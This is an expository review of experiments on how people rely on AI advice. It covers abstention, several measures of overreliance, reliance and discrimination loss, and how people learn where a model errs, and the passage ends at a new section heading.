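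A forced choice would hide much of this change, because at 31.8% the participant's best answer is still "under 21", as before. If the participant could abstain, with the payoffs used above, they would switch from overriding the AI to abstaining, because *p* has risen just past 0.3.

Overall, people relied on the AI too little. If a probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over", their first judgments were right 61.8% of the time and their revised ones 66.2%. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 76.3% of the time. Being told the AI's accuracy made little difference. When asked afterwards how accurate it was, participants who had seen the 76% figure estimated 68% on average, and the others estimated 67%.

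In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied people's beliefs about an AI's overall accuracy. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

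They compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark that treats a starting belief as a number of imagined earlier rounds. For example, a starting belief of 70% with the weight of ten rounds counts as seven successes and three failures. One more failure should lower the estimate to seven out of eleven, or 64%. On average, participants moved about half as far as the benchmark, which would put the estimate in this example at about 67%.

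Even an ideal learner learns slowly under these conditions. After three successes and seven failures in the grammar task, the same person should still estimate the AI's accuracy at ten out of twenty, or 50%, although its true accuracy is 30%. Some misplaced reliance in the early rounds is therefore reasonable.

Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about three points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants thought they were using the same assistant and could reasonably expect its performance on one task to help predict its performance on another. Participants did act on their beliefs, letting the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less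 often when they were confident in themselves.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers reanalysed the 7,200 rounds and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark, compared with 49% for all estimates. The 49% average therefore combines many estimates that did not change with fewer that moved a lot.

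Looking only at changed estimates leaves out small revisions that people rounded to nothing, so this doesn't show that the people who moved the slider were nearly ideal learners. People who left it unchanged may also have changed their minds slightly. Still, participants who never moved it in 30 rounds were about 30 points off the AI's true accuracy at both the start and end of a task, while the others went from about 31 points off to 21.

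### Experiments in which people can abstain

In much of the research on abstention, the model abstains rather than the person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes systems that decide the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person, who then has no recommendation to accept or override. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that gave advice on every personal finance decision with one that withheld it at random. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice the AI did give, and tended to make others less likely to accept it. These results don't show when people themselves choose not to answer.

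Few experiments let people abstain. The assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues includes a safe option. The more recent *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies with 3,132 participants. Participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that the AI they used almost always got wrong.

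In the first four studies, participants with access to the AI could decide whether to consult it, and in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as abstentions, along with answers such as "I don't know". Access to the AI nearly eliminated abstention in every study:

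| Study | Pay depends on accuracy | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The questions were open-ended, so rejecting the AI's answer did not reveal the right one. This simplifies the choice. With these payments, people should give an answer only if it has at least an even chance of being right. In Study 2, participants with both the AI and the payments got 17% of questions right and abstained on 2%, which works out at a loss of about six cents per question. Those with the payments but not the AI lost about one cent per question. Both groups would have done better by abstaining on every question.

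Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in abstention can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But overreliance in the stricter sense depends on what participants had reason to believe. The paper describes no accuracy figure or feedback that would have shown them the advice was unreliable, and people who have found AI assistants reliable on other questions might reasonably expect a correct answer about a film.

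Their confidence ratings support this reading. In the paid groups of Study 2, average confidence was 73.5 out of 100 with the AI, well above the point at which answering pays, and 37.7 without it. Yet participants without the AI still answered nearly four in five questions. Judging by these averages, they seem to have acted less consistently with their own beliefs than participants with the AI did. However, asking for confidence ratings may have encouraged guessing. Participants in Study 3, who gave no ratings and saw a reminder of the payments with every question, abstained more often.

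People also used the AI more carefully when errors cost them money. In Study 3 they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. The researchers did not test whether people stop abstaining to the same degree when the AI is usually right, which is the more common situation in experiments on reliance.

Asking for help is a related option, although the person still has to decide afterwards. In the third experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 336 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's recommendation for each. Some could click a button to see another person's judgment for free, but only 34% of one group and 39% of another ever did. Those who did asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the time in the first group)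 than when it was right (47%), a difference that could be due to chance.

Having the button to request a second opinion made people reject more correct recommendations but did not significantly reduce how many wrong ones they accepted. In the first group, where second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, the results looked better among the 31 people who asked at least once. They accepted 47% of wrong recommendations, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. But these people chose to ask, and Lu and colleagues could match them to the others only on recorded characteristics, such as age and education, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

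## How is overreliance measured?

Lu and colleagues counted how many wrong recommendations people accepted and how many right ones they rejected. Most measures of reliance start from counts like these. But researchers divide them by different totals, so the same person can look slightly or severely overreliant depending on the total used.

### Four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and a participant either accepts or overrides it, which makes four possible outcomes. Three rates follow from them:

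- Acceptance rate on wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Override rate on right advice = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations
- Overall agreement = all recommendations accepted ÷ all recommendations

The rate at which people accept wrong advice measures overreliance in the outcome sense, and the rate at which they override correct advice measures underreliance. Overall agreement measures neither, because it rises when people accept more advice of either kind.

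*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a convenient example because it reports all four outcomes. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The 240 participants, who all had some experience with used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications and advice from a language model, GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers picked the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants could not read this model as they could a four-line rule, but overreliance is calculated the same way for both.

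| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |

Participants overrode 30.5% of all recommendations, so overall agreement was 69.5%. They overrode 28% of the right advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and accepted 61% of the wrong advice (15.3 ÷ 25).

That 61% is hard to interpret on its own. Someone who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would accept half of the wrong recommendations. Every participant also saw advice, so the experiment can't show how many people would have misjudged the same cars without it.

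In every 100 decisions, participants' overrides corrected about 10 errors and introduced about 21. Participants made the right decision 63.9% of the time (54.2% by accepting correct recommendations and 9.7% by overriding wrong ones), whereas accepting every recommendation would have given them 75%.

### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

The researchers compared four versions of the screen. The simplest showed only the overall advice, while the most detailed also showed what the language model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a short written explanation of each conclusion.

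| | Plainest screen | Richest screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Overall agreement | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The last row follows from the first two, because three quarters of the advice was right:

- Plainest: 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8
- Richest: 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9

The paper calls this last figure "appropriate reliance", and it improved with the richest screen. But someone who accepted all the advice would score 75% without catching any errors. People with the richest screen mostly just accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than people with the plainest screen, and wrong advice 8.4 points more often.

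The change on wrong advice is less certain than the change on right advice because each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations. The differences among the four screens were clear for right advice (p < 0.001) but could be due to chance for wrong advice (p = 0.22). Better models make overreliance harder to measure because they make fewer errors.

The evidence is stronger when the screens are pooled. People who saw the separate assessments overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't (p = 0.04). The difference came from the cars on which the two assessments agreed, where showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Where the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

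Agreement between the assessments was no reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Yet accuracy on the cars with agreement rose by 3.8 points, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden that people were catching fewer errors.

### How acceptance and accuracy constrain each other

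*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows which levels of accuracy are possible at each acceptance rate. Suppose a model is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations, an acceptance rate of 70%. If those are the 7 right ones, the person gets all 10 cases right. If the person instead overrides 3 right recommendations and accepts all 3 wrong ones, they get only 4 right at the same acceptance rate.

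A useful reference point is someone who can't tell right advice from wrong and so accepts both equally often. If the model's accuracy is *m* and the acceptance rate is *A*, this person's expected accuracy is:

*A* × *m* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *m*) = (1 − *m*) + (2*m* − 1) × *A*

For a model that is right 75% of the time, this accuracy equals 25% plus half the acceptance rate. Raising the acceptance rate by ten percentage points therefore raises accuracy by five, even if people have no skill at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

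In the car experiment, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 57.5% for someone who accepts recommendations at random as often as participants with the plainest screen accepted them, and 62.1% at the acceptance rate for the richest screen. Participants scored between four and five percentage points above these figures with both screens. They were 5.1 points more accurate with the richest screen than with the plainest, and higher acceptance alone would produce about 4.6 of those points.

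The same rise in decision accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept a random half of a 70%-accurate model's recommendations, and so get 50% of their decisions right. Their accuracy rises to 60% if one kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. It also rises to 60% if another kind leads them to accept 90%, even though all the recommendations they still override are correct.

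To do better than the model alone, people must also accept a share of its recommendations greater than 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the model's accuracy. This threshold is 50% for a model that is 75% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. A person who overrides the 90% accurate model on a quarter of cases will do worse than the model, however well they choose those cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest defining overreliance as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the share that is right. By this definition, the people judging cars relied too little on the advice with both screens, since they accepted 64.9% and 74.1% of it and 75% was right. But the definition doesn't measure whether people caught errors, and they accepted most of the wrong advice.

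The paper also proposes a quality score, *Q*, which is 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate and 1 for the highest. In the car experiment, *Q* equals the share of wrong advice that people overrode, which fell from 0.44 with the plainest screen to 0.35 with the richest. *Q* would also fall if someone who accepted advice at random accepted more of it, so it is best for comparing people who accept advice about equally often.

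### Measures that need a first answer

The car experiment did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants gave an initial answer before seeing any advice, which makes several other measures possible.

For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

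Suppose a participant guesses that a flat rents for 800 euros, sees a model's estimate of 950, and settles on 900. They have moved 100 of the 150 euros towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.67. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its estimate.

The weight measures how much the advice influenced someone, but not whether it should have. If the true rent is 850 euros, the ideal weight was 0.33 and the participant moved too far toward the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, a participant who moved away from the advice, down to 700 euros, would also get 0.67. Only one of the 22 experiments used this measure, probably because most tasks involved choosing between categories.

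Experimenters can detect shifts too small to change people's answers by asking how confident they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions before and after talking to a language model. They recorded whether people adopted the model's position and how far their confidence moved towards it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios for cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

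- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Imagine a participant who judges 100 cars before and after seeing advice that is right about 75 of them:

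| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 51 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 13 |

The participant's first answer was wrong for 24 cars where the advice was right, and they switched to the advice for 18 of them, so relative AI reliance is 75%. Their first answer was right for 12 cars where the advice was wrong, and they kept it for 3, so relative self-reliance is 25%.

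A relative AI reliance of 75% is not enough to show that the participant relied on the advice well, because they also switched on 9 of the 12 cars (75%) they had been right about. They were just as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. With two possible answers, this is always true when the ratios add up to 100%. A higher sum means that people switched more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

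Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The first result alone could suggest that examples helped people recognize good advice, when people may have just switched to the AI's advice more often, even when it was wrong.

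Schemmer and colleagues designed the ratios to exclude cases in which people's first answers already matched the advice. Such matches can make people look better at telling right advice from wrong than they are. The imaginary participant accepted 92% of the right advice and 88% of the wrong advice, and this gap comes entirely from the first answers. The gap in the car experiment may partly have the same cause.

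Depending on the total that researchers divide by, the participant's overreliance can take very different values:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 22 ÷ 25 | 88% |
| Right first answers given up, out of those that met wrong advice | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all disagreements | 9 ÷ 36 | 25% |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all decisions | 22 ÷ 100 | 22% |

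In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis use the third formula, but the main text describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. Researchers who study technology's dominance over decisions also use the term differently, counting the 18 helpful switches as "beneficial over-reliance". Readers can compare overreliance rates from two papers only after checking both definitions.

The ratios also need many cases per person. In an experiment with four wrong recommendations per person, someone whose first answers are right half the time will have about two cases that count towards relative self-reliance. With two cases, their score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers can average over participants, but they learn little about any one of them.

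Low relative self-reliance doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment either. If the participant couldn't tell when the advice was wrong, accepting all of it would have given them 75 right decisions instead of 72, and a relative self-reliance of zero.

### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues allow for this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the advice. The imaginary participant sided with the advice on 27 of 36 cars, a reliance level of 75%.

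Suppose now that the participant could have used a clue. Twelve of the 36 cars had visible damage in the photographs. The participant's first answer was right about 9 of these and the advice about 3. For the other 24 cars, the advice was right about 21 and the participant about 3. If each right answer earns one point, the framework compares four scores:

- **Baseline: 75 points.** This is the better of two simple policies, always keeping one's own answer (63 points) and always accepting the advice (75).
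- **Benchmark: 81 points.** The ideal decision-maker knows the odds, keeps the first answer for damaged cars and accepts the advice for the others. This gives 9 + 21 right answers, plus the 51 on which everyone agreed and was right.
- **Benchmark at the participant's reliance level: 79.5 points on average.** This ideal decision-maker must also accept the advice on 27 cars. They accept it for all 24 undamaged cars and have to accept it for three damaged ones as well.
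- **The participant: 72 points.**

The ideal reliance level is 24 out of 36, or 67%, so the participant relied on the advice too often. But the participant lost only 1.5 points (81 − 79.5) this way, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 7.5 points lost (79.5 − 72) are discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the advice on the wrong cars. A warning to trust the system less would address the smaller loss. The participant mainly needed to learn that the system went wrong on damaged cars.

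To compare experiments, the researchers divide both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark. Here that distance is six points, which gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 1.25. Their sum is greater than 1 because the participant scored below the baseline.

The framework changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted three earlier experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions with an AI's answers, and suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people sided with the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Siding with the AI on the wrong questions reduced it far more.

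In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgments to the AI's. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

In the third experiment (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. In the original analysis, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may have made their reliance more sensible overall without helping them recognize which predictions were wrong.

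The benchmark is difficult to calculate for realistic tasks. Almost every hotel review is unique, so researchers can't observe how often an AI is right about identical reviews. If they treat each review as its own category, the benchmark is too high, because the ideal decision-maker in effect always knows whose answer is right. Grouping similar reviews together makes it too low. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both methods, but the two methods might lead to different conclusions in a smaller experiment.

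The framework also doesn't explain why people fail to tell good advice from bad. They may misjudge the AI's chances of being right or their own. The framework covers only choices between one's own answer and the advice, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value between the two.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Measuring trust with a questionnaire takes much less effort than measuring behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust ratings with behaviour in a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims and could open the documents behind it. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong.

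People who said they trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43. Trust thus accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they used the AI. Participants rated their trust after the task, so a high rating may partly reflect how often they had found the verdicts convincing.

The result calls for some caution because the overall correlation is positive, but the paper reports a negative one in each of the three groups that made up the sample. This can happen only if the groups differ a good deal in both trust and use of the AI. They did not differ significantly in either, so at least some of the reported signs are probably errors. Choosing to do more research is also closer to abstaining than to overriding.

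Even a reliable correlation of this size would concern how often people use advice, not whether they use the right advice. Someone who trusts an AI more may accept more of both its right and wrong verdicts. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) similarly found that self-reported trust broadly matched how often people followed advice. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, however, people gave higher trust ratings to the AI whose errors misled them more. A trust scale can reasonably measure how people feel about a model, but it can't replace a count of the errors they accept.

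### Which measure answers which question

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 an overreliance rate and 8 an underreliance rate. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Five of the 13 that reported an overreliance rate did not also report an underreliance rate. This omission matters because people can lower their overreliance to zero by rejecting every recommendation.

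None of these measures can detect overreliance in the stricter sense by itself, because the experimenter also has to know what each participant knew. In the device task, the experimenter would therefore count only the serviced devices that the model wrongly predicts to be faulty, and only the participants who passed the test on the rule. The acceptance rate on those cases measures strict overreliance fairly directly, although some participants may have forgotten the rule since the test.

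| Question | Measure | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people accept wrong advice and reject right advice? | Acceptance rate on wrong advice and override rate on right advice | The right answers |
| Do people improve on the model? | Accuracy, compared with accepting everything | The right answers |
| Did accuracy rise only because people accepted more? | Accuracy, compared with accepting equally often at random | The right answers |
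| Did the advice correct people's mistakes or cause new ones? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | A first answer for each case |
| How far did the advice move a numerical estimate? | Weight of advice | A first estimate for each case |
| Do people accept too often, or on the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | First answers, payoffs and enough data to estimate the odds |
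| Did people accept advice that they had good reason to reject? | Acceptance rate on wrong advice that conflicts with a rule they know | A test of the rule before the advice appears |
| How do people feel about the model? | Trust scale | A questionnaire |

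## Can people learn where a model fails?

The participant who judged 100 cars mainly needed to learn that the advice was usually wrong about damaged ones. People can discover a pattern like this by comparing the model's rule with what they know about the subject, or from feedback after repeated errors.

### Why the model's rule is not enough

As with the four-line rule for predicting arrests, knowing the device model's rule (hot and either noisy or old) isn't enough to say where it errs. That depends on what really makes devices break down:

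| What makes a device faulty | Where the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| Being hot and either noisy or old, unless recently serviced | Hot, recently serviced devices that are noisy or old |
| Being hot and either noisy or old | Nowhere |
| Being hot and noisy | Hot, quiet, old devices |
| Being hot | Hot, quiet, new devices |

The model's rule is the same in every row. With sixteen kinds of device, there are 65,536 possible sets of errors, and the rule alone doesn't exclude any of them.

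Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation computed only from the model can help people predict the model's output. Once they have seen the output, it can't help them judge whether the output is right unless they know something about the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can do with its information. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and uses a model that sorts texts by topic. The alien can learn that the model treats "basketball" as a sign of sport, but can't judge whether it should.

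Some readable models seem to be an exception because they include a risk estimate. With Rudin's point score, for example, a reader can tell that a prediction of "no arrest" will be wrong for about a quarter of the people with zero points. The reader can't get that figure from the point values alone, because it comes from records of actual arrests, and it doesn't show which of those people will be arrested.

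Knowledge of the task can mislead people too. Chen and colleagues describe a model that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. The word is informative in that dataset because people who invent a stay at a Chicago hotel tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who doesn't know this might dismiss the word as irrelevant and override the model.

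Participants in the device task already know the true rule, so those who can also read the model's rule can work out all of the model's errors without seeing any of them. People who know less about the task, or who can't see the model's rule, have to learn where the model fails from feedback.

### A game with an AI called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues designed their assembly-line game so that feedback was the only source of knowledge. Participants judged whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They never saw how Marvin decided. They also couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random. In each round, participants either accepted Marvin's recommendation or pressed a "compute" button, which produced the right answer but earned nothing:

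| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Gain 4 cents | Lose 16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its recommendation earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

Pressing the button, which the paper calls overriding Marvin, is a way of abstaining. With a real override, a participant who was certain that Marvin was wrong could give the opposite answer and earn 4 cents. In the game, that participant should press the same button as someone who is only 70% sure that Marvin is right. The choices therefore show whether people's confidence in Marvin was above or below 80%, not whether they had recognized an error.

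Under these payoffs, a less accurate AI can be worth more than a more accurate one, but only to participants who have learned when it errs. Suppose Marvin is wrong about one object in five, always of the same recognizable kind. Participants who accept everything earn nothing on average, while those who know the pattern earn 3.2 cents per object. If Marvin were instead wrong about one object in ten at random, their best option would be to accept everything, which earns an average of 2 cents per object.

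### Discovering the small circles

The paper follows one participant's learning round by round. The participant could see three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

After an early mistake, the participant began to press "compute" for small red circles. This rule was too narrow, and they kept accepting wrong recommendations about small blue circles. They eventually learned to press the button for those too, but then again accepted a wrong recommendation about a small red circle. After that, they treated all small circles alike and made no more mistakes. Most of their wrong decisions came before round 45.

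A rule can also be too broad. Someone who pressed "compute" for every small object would catch all of Marvin's errors but give up 4 cents on each small square. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs 16 cents more than pressing the button, so one missed error costs as much as four unnecessary presses. Starting with a broad rule and narrowing it down would therefore be cheaper than doing the opposite, as this participant did.

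Other participants improved too. The gap between their average earnings and the best possible earnings shrank over the rounds. At first it was especially large in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because people had not yet learned when to press the button.

### What makes a pattern of errors easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the error boundary was, how many features participants could see, and how reliably the boundary separated errors from successes.

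The researchers varied simplicity by comparing a pattern with one combination of features, such as "red and square", with a pattern that had two alternatives, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They gave different participants equivalent patterns, such as "blue and circular" instead of "red and square", in case some features were easier to notice than others. People scored higher with the simpler pattern. This suggests that the errors in the device task would be fairly hard to learn from feedback alone, since their pattern also has two alternatives, "hot, serviced and noisy, or hot, serviced and old".

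Scores generally fell as participants saw more features, probably because there were more patterns to rule out. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-feature patterns such as "small and circular", and five features allow 40. But when the number of visible features stayed the same, people scored higher if a one-part pattern named more of them, which the paper attributes to the errors becoming more specific.

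Finally, the researchers made the pattern less reliable. In three versions, Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the pattern, although not always on all of them. In the fourth, it also erred on some of the others. The payoffs give the average result of accepting in each version:

| Errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Accepting when the pattern fits | Accepting otherwise |
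|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The best policy is always to press "compute" if the object fits the pattern and to accept the recommendation otherwise. The share of participants who chose correctly rose over time to 100% in the first three versions but stayed close to 50% in the fourth.

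Bad luck alone doesn't explain the 50%, because someone who knew the pattern would still have made the choice that turned out best in 85% of rounds. Participants in the fourth version also had less reason to learn the pattern. Accepting a recommendation about the other objects earned them only 1 cent on average, and roughly one time in seven it cost them 16 cents. These losses also made the pattern harder to find, because participants could take them as a sign that Marvin was unreliable on every kind of object.

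The version with a 70% error rate had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the participants trusted it. The paper interprets this as a sign that less reliable patterns make Marvin hard to trust. But some of the distrust may have been sensible. If an object was of the kind that Marvin usually got wrong, pressing the button was the better choice even when Marvin happened to be right.

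The experiment was small, with 25 workers per condition. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, but this probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn the pattern, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. Participants also had no skill at the task, so they couldn't recognize a wrong recommendation from Marvin the first time it appeared, as a doctor who knows something about patients sometimes can.

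### First impressions

What people learn from feedback depends on which errors they see first. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by giving students 30 cooking videos and a search tool that used AI to find actions and objects in them. The students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things that the AI recognized well, and four involved things that it often missed or misidentified. Half of the 110 students in the analysis started with the AI's strengths and half with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the video segments behind the AI's answer and its confidence in each detected object.

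Students who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated how well the AI recognized the things it was good at, and were less confident in these estimates. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they judged its weaknesses, perhaps because some of the errors were hard to find. Students could easily check the few videos the AI had listed as matches, but to find a match it had missed, they had to search all the others.

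Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression made students rely on the AI too much. The evidence is indirect, because they counted wrong answers about the rules, not how often students accepted wrong search results. The order of the rules explained only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Tiredness or hurry is another possible cause, because students who started with the AI's strengths reached the difficult rules last.

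Explanations did not remove the effect of order. In a simulation test at the end, students correctly predicted the AI's output about 60% of the time both with and without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

Two larger experiments found much weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed people blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face, and gave them six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people saw the same 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group the AI's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same.

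The three groups placed the box about equally well and gave nearly identical trust ratings. Order had its clearest effect when the AI misplaced the box in a difficult photograph. In those cases, the final boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped with the AI's box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and were told between them that the AI had been updated. Its accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update.

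The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the studies. People looking at a photograph can judge the box directly, so they hardly need a general impression of the AI. The students with the cooking videos had to choose which results to check, and someone who thinks well of an AI may check less. First impressions therefore probably matter most when checking takes effort.

### Strengths and weaknesses by subject

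Marvin's errors depended on simple features such as size and shape. With a general-purpose AI, people also have to learn which subjects it is good at. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). In their experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AIs and people with similar accuracy on each subject. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

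Without feedback, workers expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. With feedback, they adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

To find out whether workers saw the AI as having separate strengths, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on the difference between the two:

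expected score = *f*(ability − difficulty)

The researchers applied this formula to workers' predictions of the AI's scores to estimate how able workers believed the AI was. One version assumed that workers credited the AI with a single overall ability, and the other with a separate ability for each subject. The researchers fitted both versions to each worker's first 12 estimates and tested them on the last four. The version with separate abilities predicted these somewhat better, so workers did distinguish between subjects. It gave the worker's actual answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing.

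But workers expected an AI that was good at one subject to be good at the others, much more than they did for people, although true scores were about as correlated across subjects for AIs as for people. After one round with the less accurate AIs, workers lowered their estimates for all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating the AI in mathematics and video games. Feedback about the AI's weak subjects therefore made their estimates for its stronger ones less accurate. Biswas and colleagues found something similar when people carried beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next.

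The AIs got some questions right and some wrong in every subject, which resembles the version of the Marvin game in which participants hardly learned. The trivia workers also saw only total scores, so they couldn't look for patterns among individual errors. Because they never received advice from the AIs, the experiment can't show how much their mistaken beliefs would have affected their reliance on them.

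### Errors on easy and hard tasks

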